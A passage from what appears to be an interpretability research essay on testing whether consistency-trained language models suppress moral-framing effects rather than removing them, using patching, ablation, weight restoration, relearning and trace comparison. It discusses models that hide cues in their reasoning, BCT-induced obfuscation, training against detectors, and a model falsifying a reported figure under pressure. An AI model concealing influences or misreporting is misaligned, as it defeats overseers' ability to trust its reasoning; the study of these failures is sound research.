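In the simplest version of this test, we patch the trained model's residual stream from one telling into the other, one layer at a time. A verdict that never changes doesn't rule out a frame-dependent evaluation, because the cancelling model gives the same result. The patch moves the score and the frame record together, so the late layer subtracts the right amount for the patched-in telling.

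Swapping only the score breaks that match. When the condemning run receives the +2 from the sympathetic run, the late layer still adds 3 to correct for the condemning telling, which gives +5. The output moves by 6, the size of the original frame effect.

In a real network we don't know which coordinates hold the score, but we can swap smaller pieces, such as the output of a single attention head or MLP. We can also swap only the last token's activation. Later heads can still attend to the original story, so a correction that depends on its tokens will no longer match the evaluation. If the model is suppressing variation, some of these partial swaps should move the verdict a lot, and different components should move it in opposite directions, whereas if its agreement is grounded, all the effects should be small. As with Gemma's opposing heads, we need to run the same swaps on the untrained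 model to show what training added.

Looking for a single direction that holds the score can produce a false positive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap along one direction can change a model's answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. To adapt their example to the ignoring model, suppose it has three coordinates, (f, 0, m), and later layers never read the first. The second is zero in every normal run, but a later layer adds three times its value to the score. If we copy the sympathetic run into the condemning run along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates, the activation changes from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), and the output changes from −1 to +2. The swap created this leaning, but we could mistake it for one that the model had suppressed.

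This also happens in real models. Given a sentence in which one person hands something to another, GPT-2 Small can name the recipient. Makelov and colleagues searched one of its MLP layers for a direction that controlled the answer. Swapping activations along that direction reduced the model's average preference for the right name by 46.7%, although swapping the layer's entire activation slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

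They note that the same result could also be described as the layer containing two directions whose effects normally cancel, but they think it unlikely that so many layers would contain such pairs. In a consistency-trained model, however, cancellation is the hypothesis we are testing. A large effect from one direction and no effect from the whole layer could therefore mean either suppression or an artefact.

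Two checks help to tell a cancelled frame effect from a dormant pathway. First, the effect should survive when we remove the part of the direction that later layers can't read, as it largely did for a direction in GPT-2's residual stream (127.5%, down from 140.7%). Second, the activation along the remaining part should differ between the two tellings without any intervention. The cancelling model's score is +2 for one telling and −4 for the other, while the dormant coordinate is zero for both. Taking the direction from the untrained model is also safer than searching the trained one for whatever changes its verdict, because that search can select dormant pathways as easily as real ones.

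### Removing the frame direction

In *amnesic probing*, researchers find the directions in a model's activations that a probe uses to predict some property, remove them, and run the rest of the model. If this changes the model's behaviour more than removing random directions does, they conclude that the model was using the property.

An untrained model's frame effect should shrink under this treatment, as Gemma's did. A consistency-trained model has hardly any frame effect left to shrink, and the prediction reverses. When we replace the cancelling model's frame record with its average of zero, the late layer has nothing to subtract, and the outputs return to +2 and −4. It would be hard to explain why deleting information about the frame makes the verdict depend on the frame unless the model had been using that information to correct itself, so I would find a positive result quite convincing.

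A negative result is much weaker evidence. The score m + 3f also carries information about the frame, so removing directions until no linear probe can read the frame would remove the 3f as well, leaving nothing to correct. The model would then output −1 for both tellings, just like the ignoring model. We should therefore remove a few directions at a time and record the verdict after each step. If the model is suppressing variation, a frame effect should appear partway through and then disappear. (If the procedure reaches the score first, the effect will appear with its sign reversed, because the late layer will subtract a push that is no longer there.) We should also intervene at a layer after the model has formed its evaluation, because removing the frame earlier would prevent both the push and the correction.

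Removing directions also produces activations that no text would produce, and later layers may respond to them erratically. We therefore need to remove the same number of random directions as a control, as the Gemma study did. We can also replace the removed values with values from another dilemma instead of an average, and check that the model still answers ordinary questions sensibly.

Other components may also compensate for what we remove. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that normally inactive components can take over when a researcher ablates an earlier one. If a second late layer subtracts whatever the first one misses, ablating the first leaves the output at −1, so we see no change. To prevent this, we can hold the later components at the values they had before the ablation, or ablate several candidates together.

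Removing a component and restoring it can also lead to different conclusions about its role. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a case in which removing the second layer's attention left a copying task largely intact, yet restoring part of that attention in a corrupted run was enough to recover the task. The first layer already produced the answer, so the model did not need the second. Ablation alone would not have shown that the second layer could produce it too.

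### Restoring parts of the untrained model

Consistency training changes the model's weights, and a researcher who has both versions can undo that change one piece at a time. In the toy model, restoring the untrained late layer brings back the frame effect in the cancelling model, and restoring the untrained early layer brings it back in the ignoring model. The return of the frame effect is therefore not evidence of suppression by itself. Restoring every layer would bring it back in either case, because that recreates the untrained model. The interpretation depends on whether the restored layer comes before or after the evaluation.

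*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) interprets a similar test differently. It examines image classifiers trained to forget a category, and inserts the original model's features for that category into the trained model. If the classifier recognises the category again, the paper concludes that training had only suppressed the features. The toy model gives the opposite result. If we insert the untrained midway activations, +2 and −4 with their frame records, the ignoring model passes them on and its frame effect returns. The cancelling model subtracts the effect again and outputs −1. Recovery in this test shows that the later layers can still use the feature, but the trained model may no longer compute it.

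For moral framing, a better test is a hybrid with the trained model's lower layers and the untrained model's upper layers. If the trained lower layers still produce a frame-dependent evaluation, the untrained upper layers will pass it on to the output. But if a Gemma hybrid switched to untrained weights at layer 20, the frame-carrying heads in layers 23 and 24 could rebuild the effect from a harmless record of the frame. Switching above layer 24 largely avoids this, though it can only reveal corrections made above the switch.

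Restored layers may also bring back much more than frame sensitivity. We can measure how much of the lost frame effect returns as

recovery = (effect after restoring − effect after training) / (effect before training − effect after training)

Suppose training reduced Gemma's shift from 12.18 to 1, and restoring one layer raised it to 9. That would recover 8 / 11.18, or about 72%, of the lost shift. If the restoration also undid about 72% of everything else that training had changed, such as the model's tone or its verdicts on unframed cases, we would have learned little about frames. We should therefore measure those changes too, and restore the same layer in a copy that received only ordinary fine-tuning, to see what mixing two sets of weights does by itself.

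The recovered effect should also match the original one. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) illustrates this with small networks that stop reporting one attribute of their input. Restoring a saved bias term let the networks detect the attribute again. Taking the absolute value of the suppressed score did too, but it also gave false alarms when the attribute was absent. For moral framing, we can compare the recovered shifts with the original ones on each dilemma. A real recovery should reproduce most of the cases in which the sympathetic telling originally backfired. An unstable model would also give different verdicts on the two tellings, but not in the same pattern.

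### Whether fine-tuning removes a computation or bypasses it

Jain and colleagues found something close to the cancelling model in a counting task. They trained a small network to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b* in strings that had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The network could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the original count. The task made this shortcut easy, and a larger learning rate left less of the old computation readable.

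Working with natural text in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Medium with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two responses. The model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights that promote toxic words hardly changed. Small adjustments across the layers had moved the residual stream away from the region that activates those weights, and the researchers could undo the effect of the training by reactivating them. This is more like bypassing the weights than letting them activate and then cancelling their output.

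The mechanism turned out to be more spread out than that. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested four models, including GPT-2 Medium. They took each model before DPO and patched the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity, setting them to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. DPO had shifted nearly all the neurons a little. After training, 52% to 58% of them contributed less to toxicity, while the rest contributed more and partly offset the reduction. Patching the neurons that contributed less reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model and more than 100% in two.

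If consistency training works like this, restoring any single component might recover only a few per cent of the frame effect even though the model is suppressing it. We would need to restore larger and larger groups of components, starting with those that changed most along the judgment direction, and compare how much of the effect they recover with how much random groups of the same size recover.

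Later findings differ on how concentrated the changes from training are. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, copied activations from the chatbot version of Llama-3.2-1B into the pretrained version and found that the middle layers had most of the effect on the pretrained version's preference for responses people had favoured. But the study covers one pair of models and 80 pairs of responses. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six preference-training methods on three families of models and found that the internal changes differed by both method and family. Their study used no causal interventions, so it doesn't show which changes affect behaviour, but it is still a reason not to assume that BCT and ACT act in the same place, or that either acts in the same place in every model.

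Training may also have changed the model along directions we would not expect. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in one plane, chosen on theoretical grounds, into the original model raised its accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the coordinates along the directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%. This suggests looking for a hidden frame effect by restoring the directions that training changed most, as well as the frame direction.

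Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, come closest to the restoration test, though they used multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. They found the attention heads that carry a hint's influence and copied those heads' weights from pretrained models into the chatbot versions. The chatbots followed hints about as often as before. To check the method, they copied early layers from a fine-tuned model into a pretrained one, which made it follow hints more often. But a copied head still gets its input from the chatbot's own layers, so the null result only shows that the copied weights don't account for the difference in how often the two versions follow hints.

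Gupta and colleagues had more success swapping attention patterns. In two families of models, the last stage of training had made hints more influential. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions before and after that stage moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level. In the first controls, some random sets of six layers moved the effect just as far in one family, but those sets included the layer with the main head that passes the hint on. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets per family, all avoiding the important layers, and none moved the effect by as much as 30%. In Gemma, control layers for a framing test should likewise avoid layers 23 and 24.

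A different kind of swap can show whether training changed how a model processes a story or how it answers afterwards. For each token, a model stores vectors that its attention heads use when it generates later tokens. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged these vectors between original and fine-tuned models on 12 tasks. Habits of style, sycophancy and harmful tendencies mostly transferred with the vectors, while skills such as extracting records mostly stayed with the weights. Sycophancy transferred most fully when they also exchanged the vectors for the answer as the model generated it.

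To apply this to framing, we would let the untrained model read the story and the consistency-trained model give the verdict. If the frame effect returns, training changed how the model reads. If it doesn't, the trained model is probably correcting for the frame while answering. We would need to check that the replies still make sense, because the swap can break a model. In one task, up to 41% of completions fell into repetition loops. Loos and Eberle used light fine-tuning, and models with heavier fine-tuning seemed to depend less on the stored vectors.

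### Retraining to see whether the frame effect returns

The relearning test trains the consistency-trained model a little more and counts the steps until frame sensitivity returns. If the model only suppressed the effect, the effect should return faster than a comparable model could learn it for the first time. If the effect is gone, the two models should take about the same number of steps.

Jain and colleagues ran this comparison on small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. The control's pretraining data contained no twists. Before retraining, one of the fine-tuned models wrote twists in the same share of its stories as the control.

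| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to stop writing twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The control itself rose from 12% to 31% in 30 steps. Without it, we might have mistaken a rise like that for the return of a hidden ability. The result can also depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) studies image generators, and its control is a model retrained without the material the others were meant to forget. On handwritten digits, every model that had "forgotten" a class relearned it less than the control did, but on celebrity faces, every such model relearned more.

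The choice of retraining data matters at least as much. Any model will eventually learn to follow the frame if we train it on examples in which the verdict does. Unrelated data avoids this problem but may not bring back an effect that is only suppressed. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that most of its models recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge even after harmless retraining. But *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which edited models so that they no longer revealed a memorised secret, had a different result. The secret came back within one to three steps when the training data contained it, but not after 50 steps on background text, even though a probe could still read it perfectly.

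Unrelated training can also create a sensitivity. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. In chat format, the model followed misleading hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. So if a consistency-trained model starts following frames after ordinary chat training, the chat training itself may have created that sensitivity.

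A model can also seem to resist relearning because training has damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore looks for damage outside the forgotten material before counting slow relearning as resistance. A test for moral framing should likewise check that the model still responds to changes in the facts, both before and after retraining.

Even if the frame effect returned quickly, we could not tell whether the model had been correcting for it or had lost the connection between tone and verdict. To get from −1 / −1 back to +2 / −4, the cancelling model has to lose a correction of weight 3 and the ignoring model has to regain a frame weight of 3, so the change is the same size. In a real network, the ignoring model might have kept all the machinery for judging by tone and lost only its link to the verdict, in which case the effect could return just as quickly. The relearning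 test measures how easily the frame effect can come back, which matters to a developer who plans further training. We need the hybrid or the frame-removal test to tell whether the model still computes the effect.

The control is also hard to obtain for moral framing, because it would have to be a chatbot that never responded to frames, and all ten tuned models in *Decoded but Unused* favoured the sympathetic tellings. An easier option is to train the consistency-trained model to follow a feature that never affected its verdicts, such as the day of the week in the story, and compare the number of training steps this takes with the number needed to bring back the frame effect. The new feature should be about as easy for a probe to read as the frame. A weekday may be harder to read, since it appears once while tone runs through the whole story. Without a close match, the frame effect might return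 faster only because the frame is easier to detect.

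## Comparing the reasons a model gives across framings

Restoring layers and retraining both require access to a model's weights. Comparing reasons requires only the *reasoning trace*, the text in which many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone who can read it can check whether the model gives the same reasons in every telling of a dilemma. Matching reasons suggest grounded agreement, but only if those reasons determine the model's verdict. Some forms of consistency training teach a model to write matching reasons whether or not those reasons determine its verdict.

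### The trace test

The test reuses the crossed texts from the probing test, in which each dilemma is written in several frames, with and without one changed fact in each frame. The researcher samples perhaps 50 traces on each text, with some randomness, and records the final verdict of each trace.

Using a list the researcher fixed in advance, coders then note which considerations the model cites and divide 100 points among them according to how heavily the argument relies on each. For the servant's story, the list might include his inability to consent, his death, the girl's survival and his loyalty. Coders also need to record which side each consideration supports. A model might cite his loyalty in the household's favour in one telling and as something the household exploited in another, and a coder who wrote "loyalty" for both would miss the disagreement.

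The researcher also has to decide what counts as a consideration. One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewriting instructions adds a line such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing", which is social pressure but may also be weak evidence about the case. Another removes admissions such as "I probably overreacted". If a model cited the admission only after reading the original post, its reasons would differ because the rewrite left out a fact.

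Next, the researcher measures how similar the reasons are. For two traces a and b,

overlap(a, b) = Σ min(w(a, i), w(b, i))

where w(a, i) is the share of points that consideration i gets in trace a. Suppose one trace gives 60% to the lack of consent, 20% to the death and 20% to the girl's survival, and another gives 40%, 20% and 40%. The overlap is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8.

A model's reasons vary even when it reads the same text twice, so the overlap between frames means little by itself. We need the average overlap between traces on the same telling (W), between traces on different tellings of the same dilemma (B), and between traces on different dilemmas (C):

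reason agreement = (B − C) / (W − C)

If W is 0.80, B is 0.77 and C is 0.50, the agreement is (0.77 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.9. In that case, changing the frame alters the reasons only slightly more than resampling the same frame does.

C matters because models write about very different dilemmas in much the same way. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. A language model sorted the responses into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for human adults, and the average stage differed by only 0.33 between the dilemmas with the highest and lowest averages. A researcher who coded traces by stage would find near-perfect agreement between frames,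 but also between different dilemmas, such as a runaway trolley and a broken promise. The stages describe the style of an argument rather than the facts it uses, so this result doesn't show that models cite the same considerations everywhere.

Style can also change during training without any improvement in judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the model's use of words like "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation between its first and second pass through the training dilemmas, while it used "because" and "though" less often. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Coders should therefore record the facts a model relies on, not its phrasing.

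In the last step, the researcher changes a fact that the model cites in both frames and checks whether the verdict changes by the same amount in each. If the model condemns the household because the servant could not consent, its verdict should be less severe in both frames when the servant understood the danger and volunteered.

### A case where the reasons match but the frame decides

Suppose we rewrite the servant's story so that both tellings report the same facts, including that he could not consent. We then ask two consistency-trained models whether the household's actions were justified. Both models usually answer no, and both give the lack of consent as the main reason in each telling.

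The first model scores the act at m in either frame. The second has a leftover frame effect and scores it at m + 1.5f, where f is +1 for the sympathetic telling and −1 for the condemning one. The value of m is −2 with the original facts and +1 if the servant volunteered. Each score is the log-odds of a "Yes", so we can convert it into a probability.

| Share of "Yes" answers | Sympathetic telling | Condemning telling |
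|---|---|---|
| Ignores the frame, he could not consent | 12% | 12% |
| Ignores the frame, he volunteered | 73% | 73% |
| Leftover frame effect, he could not consent | 38% | 3% |
| Leftover frame effect, he volunteered | 92% | 38% |

With the original facts, the majority verdict is "No" in all four cases, and nothing in the traces looks suspicious. If the servant volunteers instead, the second model's verdict depends on the framing. It switches to "Yes" in the sympathetic telling but remains mostly "No" in the condemning one. The model's original reason for condemning the household no longer applies, so it gives another, such as the servant's death.

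The changed fact moves the second model's score by 3 in both tellings, so a researcher who compared only the size of the response would conclude that the model treats the tellings alike. We also need to compare the scores themselves, or the shares of "Yes" answers, before and after the change. (In other models a fact might count for less in one frame than in the other, and then the sizes would differ too.)

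The cancelling model would pass this test, because its answers match those of the model that ignores the frame. The trace might still reveal the correction if it acts only on the final answer. The model could focus on the servant's courage in one telling and on his exploitation in the other, then give the same verdict. That difference would be a good reason to try the interventions from the previous section, but it wouldn't prove suppression, because a model may simply discuss whatever the telling emphasises.

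### How often models mention what influenced them

A model, like a person, can be swayed by one thing and give a different reason for its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits Turpin and colleagues with demonstrating this in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and the models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning never mentioned those features.

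Models trained to reason at length mention such influences more often, but not reliably. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two of these models multiple-choice questions with hints. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The rate also varied by type of hint, from 53.9% for hints that gave the user's opinion to 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

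These percentages depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that some of the methods barely agreed on the sycophancy hints.

The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. Reasoning models produce a private "thinking" text and then a visible answer, which often includes its own explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for references to the hint in 10,506 cases where the hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of cases the reference appeared only in the thinking text, and in 0.5% only in the answer. Coders in a trace test should therefore record the two texts separately. A reference to the hint isn't necessarily an admission that it influenced the answer, because a model can mention a hint, claim to set it aside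 and follow it anyway.

These results all come from questions with a correct answer and a hint in one place. Moral framing is probably harder to acknowledge. A model can easily write "The user suggested B", and a coder can easily find it, but when an affectionate description of the servant sways the answer, there may be nothing so specific to mention. So if a model doesn't mention the framing, I would treat that as very weak evidence that the framing had no effect.

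### Testing whether a cited reason changed the verdict

Instead of trusting the text, a researcher can stop a trace partway and let the model finish it many times. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use this to measure how much each step contributes:

advantage of a step = chance of the original answer after the step − chance of the original answer before it

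They estimated each chance from 50 continuations. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

One of their experiments tested moral judgments on 100 personal conflicts from the Scruples dataset in which readers largely agreed that the author was in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B judged each conflict with and without a cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong. It reached the suggested verdict 37% of the time without the cue and 95% with it. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In most of the cued traces, the verdict was nearly settled before the model wrote any reasoning, and nothing it then wrote changed the verdict much.

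We can apply the same measurement to the model with the leftover frame effect. Its chance of saying "No" starts at 62% in the sympathetic telling and 97% in the condemning one. Suppose the sentence about consent raises the first figure to 90% and leaves the second at 97%. The facts are the same in both tellings, so the difference in the stated reason's effect must come from the telling or from sampling noise.

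A step can have zero advantage and still be necessary. Du and colleagues point out that a model may need to compute part of a logical expression to get the answer, but if it always does so correctly, that step won't change the chance of success. Similarly, if a model reliably detects the lack of consent in a story, its judgment could depend entirely on that fact, yet the sentence mentioning it would have zero advantage. Changing the fact in the story is the better test of this dependence.

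The study also gives a reason to distrust the coders' weights. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the consequential steps in mathematical reasoning from the text alone. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that sampling noise allows. Models trained for the task did much better on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but still did poorly on traces that ended in a right one. If moral traces are similar, the 100 points measure how much the argument emphasises a consideration, which may be quite different from how much it affects the verdict.

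### Why BCT trains silence about the cue

BCT trains the model on stored responses that never mention the cue. If the model begins a sentence with "The user seems to prefer B, but…", the loss penalises it for departing from the stored text, even if the sentence helps the model resist the cue. The model can therefore lower its loss both by no longer following the cue and by no longer mentioning it.

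Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested whether the second change can outlast the first, so that a model still follows the cue but has stopped mentioning it. They also proposed an alternative, *rate matching*, which trains only the behaviour that should be consistent. The model answers each question many times with the cue and many times without it, and a reward pushes the share of cue-following answers in the first group towards the share in the second:

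reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

Here p is the share of responses to the cued prompt that give the suggested answer, and p_ref is the share for the clean prompt. T is 1 if this response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue then gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Once the two rates match, every reward is zero. The reward doesn't depend on the wording of the reasoning, so a response that discusses the cue and rejects it gets the same reward as one that gives the same answer without mentioning it.

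#### The experiment

Imran and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they told to reason step by step, and on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which does so by default. They used six cues, each of which pointed to a wrong answer:

- a statement that the user tends to prefer that answer
- an irrelevant fun fact about it
- someone else's argument for it
- an earlier turn in which the model appears to have already chosen it
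- example questions that mark the right answer with a black square, followed by a test question that marks the wrong one
- example questions with wrong answers

Training used only the third cue, on fairly easy questions about logic and everyday situations. The test used all six cues on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions. BCT trained on 2,048 pairs. Rate matching trained on 64 questions but sampled 128 responses to each version of each question, which takes far more computation per question.

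Rate matching and BCT both reduced how often adding the trained cue switched the model to the suggested answer, and BCT reduced it more. On the other five cues, the two methods did about equally well in Llama. In GPT-OSS-20B, rate matching lowered the average switch rate across those five cues, but BCT did not, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to stick to the answer planted in an earlier turn.

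The researchers measured verbalisation, or how often the models mentioned the cue, only on questions where adding the cue had switched the answer to the suggested one. BCT substantially reduced this rate, both for the trained cue and on average for the other five. In a control that applied BCT to two copies of the clean prompt, the rate stayed close to its original level, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain the drop.

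Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any of the five untrained cues, and GPT-OSS-20B mentioned them more often on average. The only significant drop was in GPT-OSS-20B's mentions of the trained cue. The reward can cause this drop without measuring mentions. If most responses that discuss the cue also follow it, penalising responses that follow the cue will also discourage discussing it.

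#### Switches that happen by chance

The study sampled one response with the cue and one without it, so some of the answers it counted as switched had changed by chance. Training can change the mix of real and chance switches, which can shift the verbalisation rate even if the model is just as open about the cue as before. Suppose a cue sways a model on 20% of questions, another 10% switch by chance, and the model mentions the cue in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Its verbalisation rate is 60%. If training reduces the cue's real influence to 5% of questions and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 40%.

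I doubt that this explains the main result. In GPT-OSS-20B, BCT left the average switch rate on untrained cues roughly unchanged, but mentions of those cues still fell. In Llama, rate matching reduced switching on untrained cues about as much as BCT did, but mentions did not fall significantly. Chance switches could still explain part of the exception, since rate matching reduced switching on the trained cue.

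The measure is also lenient. It counts any text that would make no sense without the cue, so someone who didn't know which cue to look for would probably notice fewer mentions.

### What matching moral reasons mean after BCT

Suppose a developer applies BCT to moral dilemmas and stores the model's full responses to each dilemma's abstract telling. Training teaches the model to repeat the reasons and verdict from those responses when it reads the sympathetic and condemning tellings. If BCT works, B will be close to W and the reason agreement close to 1. The training target guarantees this result, so it can't show that those reasons now determine the verdict.

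BCT could hide evidence of a framing's influence. Before BCT, a model might write that the servant's devotion makes the household's choice easier to accept, which shows that the sympathetic telling is influencing it. After BCT, the telling could have the same influence, but the trace might contain only the stored argument about consent. Imran and colleagues found this pattern with hints on multiple-choice questions, but nobody has shown that it happens with moral framing.

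The changed-fact test is still informative after BCT, as long as the changed versions were not in the training data. A model that has only learned to write about consent may still condemn the household when the servant volunteers, or may respond to the change in only one framing.

Reasons that match across tellings would mean more after rate matching, because that method doesn't train the reasons directly. Rate matching also suits moral dilemmas because it doesn't need a clean prompt. The developer can use the average rate across all tellings as the target, although Imran and colleagues tested only the version with a clean prompt. But if a model calls an act justified 80% of the time in one telling and 20% in the other, the target is 50%, and a model that answered at random would meet it.

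### Shifts between ethical theories within a trace

A model's reasons can also change within a single trace. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An asked three models to reason about 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps. At each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories: Kant's ethics of duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement between people. The theory with the most points changed in 55% to 58% of transitions between steps. Only 16% to 18% of traces kept the same leading theory throughout.

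These figures probably make the reasoning look more erratic than it is. A step with 26 points for duty and 25 for utility counts as a duty step, and if the next step reverses the two numbers, that counts as a shift. In most traces the points were spread widely across the theories, with an average evenness of 93% to 94% of the maximum. Four steps that each used a single, different theory would reach only 86%, so steps must often have mixed several theories. The prompt also told the models to consider multiple perspectives at the third step, where all three moved towards utilitarianism.

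Shifting between moral theories isn't necessarily a fault. In a separate experiment, six OpenAI models using structured reasoning were 60.8% accurate when they could combine theories and 53.4% accurate when they had to use just one. A model can reach its verdict in every framing by weighing the same promise against the same harm, even if a coder assigns those two considerations to different theories.

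The study combines three measures of steadiness into a score called Moral Representation Consistency (MRC):

MRC = [S + (1 − D) + (1 − H)] / 3

S is the share of steps led by the trace's most common theory, and D is the share of moves from one step to the next where the leading theory changes. H is how evenly the points are spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. If duty leads the first, second and fourth steps and utility leads the third, S is 0.75 and D is 0.67. If H is 0.94, the MRC is about 0.38.

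The score uses no activations, despite its name. It is also computed separately for each trace, so it can't show whether a model's reasons agree across framings. A model whose reasoning appealed only to duty in the sympathetic framing and only to consequences in the condemning framing would get a perfect score on both.

The score may also not measure coherence as a reader would understand it. It correlated at 0.96 with a language model's coherence ratings, but that model had seen the theory labels and was told to rate traces lower for switching between theories. The authors accept that this isn't independent validation. Human raters, who didn't see the labels, gave the study's three categories of trace average ratings of 81.2, 81.3 and 81.2 out of 100.

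The study's persuasion test is more relevant to framing. The researchers took 20 steady traces and 20 shifting ones and challenged each verdict in three ways. When the challenge recast the case in terms of consequences, the model changed or modified its judgment in 8 of the 20 steady cases and 16 of the 20 shifting ones. Appeals to authority had the same effect in nearly all cases in both groups. Shifts within a trace might therefore help to identify verdicts that reframing the case could overturn. But the difficulty of the dilemmas could explain both the shifts and the changed judgments, and 20 cases per group is a small sample.

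### Judging as an observer and acting as a participant

A change of viewpoint counts as a change of framing if the facts stay the same. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares asking a model what someone else should do with putting the model in that person's place. The main set has 248 scenarios, each with pressure to break a moral norm. In one, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, depends on reporting an average below 30 minutes. The model can enter the true figure, enter 29 or ask for an extension.

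OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When the prompt told the model that it was Dana, it entered the false figure, 29, in 20 of 32 attempts. It acted against its own judgment in about one in five scenarios, but the study had selected those scenarios partly by how the model acted in them. The model could also reason before judging, but had to act by giving a single letter. When the model gave both its judgment and its action as single letters, and the study used all 586 scenarios in its wider set, the pressure widened the gap between acting and judging by only 1.8 percentage points.

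Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a 2.8-point gap on the same measure. Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same pretrained Llama weights, showed no detectable gap. Post-training can therefore determine whether a change of viewpoint affects a model's choice under pressure.

Reasoning brought the action closer to the judgment. Reblitz-Richardson let the acting model write up to 512 tokens about what was at stake, and compared this with having it restate the situation within the same limit. Reasoning lowered the probability of the norm-breaking option by 35 points in Llama and 7.7 points in OLMo-3, which rarely finished within the limit. Without any reasoning, a single sentence naming the norm had about a third of that effect in OLMo-3.

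In these scenarios, following the norm was nearly always the less harmful option, so the models could have been responding to either the norm or the harm. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built 264 scenarios in which following the norm conflicts with preventing harm. The agent can wait for a required written approval while someone else suffers a loss, openly break the rule to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which follows the rule but is too late to help.

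Reasoning still moved all three models in this test away from preventing the loss. OLMo-3 moved towards following the rule. Llama moved towards contacting the approver, and the effect was only about a seventh as large as on the main set. GPT-OSS-20B chose to prevent the loss in 54% of scenarios when it had to answer at once and in 25% after reasoning. Of its 44 direct switches between following the rule and breaking it, 42 were towards following it. The author reviewed ten of the scenarios and would have broken the rule in nine.

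A model that reasons this way could give the same verdict from both viewpoints and cite the same rule each time. If changing the rule changed the verdict equally from both viewpoints, the model would pass the trace test, and its agreement would rest on a consideration. But it might still be giving too little weight to the person who suffers the loss. Researchers should therefore change the considerations a model leaves out of its reasons as well as the ones it cites.

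The same design could show whether a consistent model corrects for framing in its written reasoning. We would ask for a verdict on each telling before the model reasons and again afterwards. If the first answers differ but the final ones agree, the trace may contain the correction, and we can look for the step where the verdict changes. But a forced first answer is a rough guide to a model's leaning. In one check, GPT-OSS-20B's forced choice matched the answer it gave when responding normally only 69% of the time, so some first answers would differ for reasons unrelated to the frame.

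## When the internal measurement becomes a training target

BCT trains a model to write the same reasons for every version of a prompt, so matching reasons mean less after BCT than before it. ACT trains the model's activations to match across versions, so matching activations also mean less after ACT. If a model's activations on two tellings are close together, that is evidence about how the model handles frames, unless training directly rewarded the closeness, in which case it mostly shows that the training worked.

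The blog post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* has an example about misaligned AI, which can easily be adapted to framing. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models for consistency, and 100 end up with grounded agreement and 900 with suppressed variation. A small frame gap appears in 90% of the grounded models and 10% of the suppressed ones, which makes 90 models of each kind. A model with a small gap therefore has a 50% chance of being grounded, up from 10%. If the developer instead adds the gap to the loss and trains every model until its gap is small, all 1,000 models pass, and passing no longer helps identify the grounded ones.

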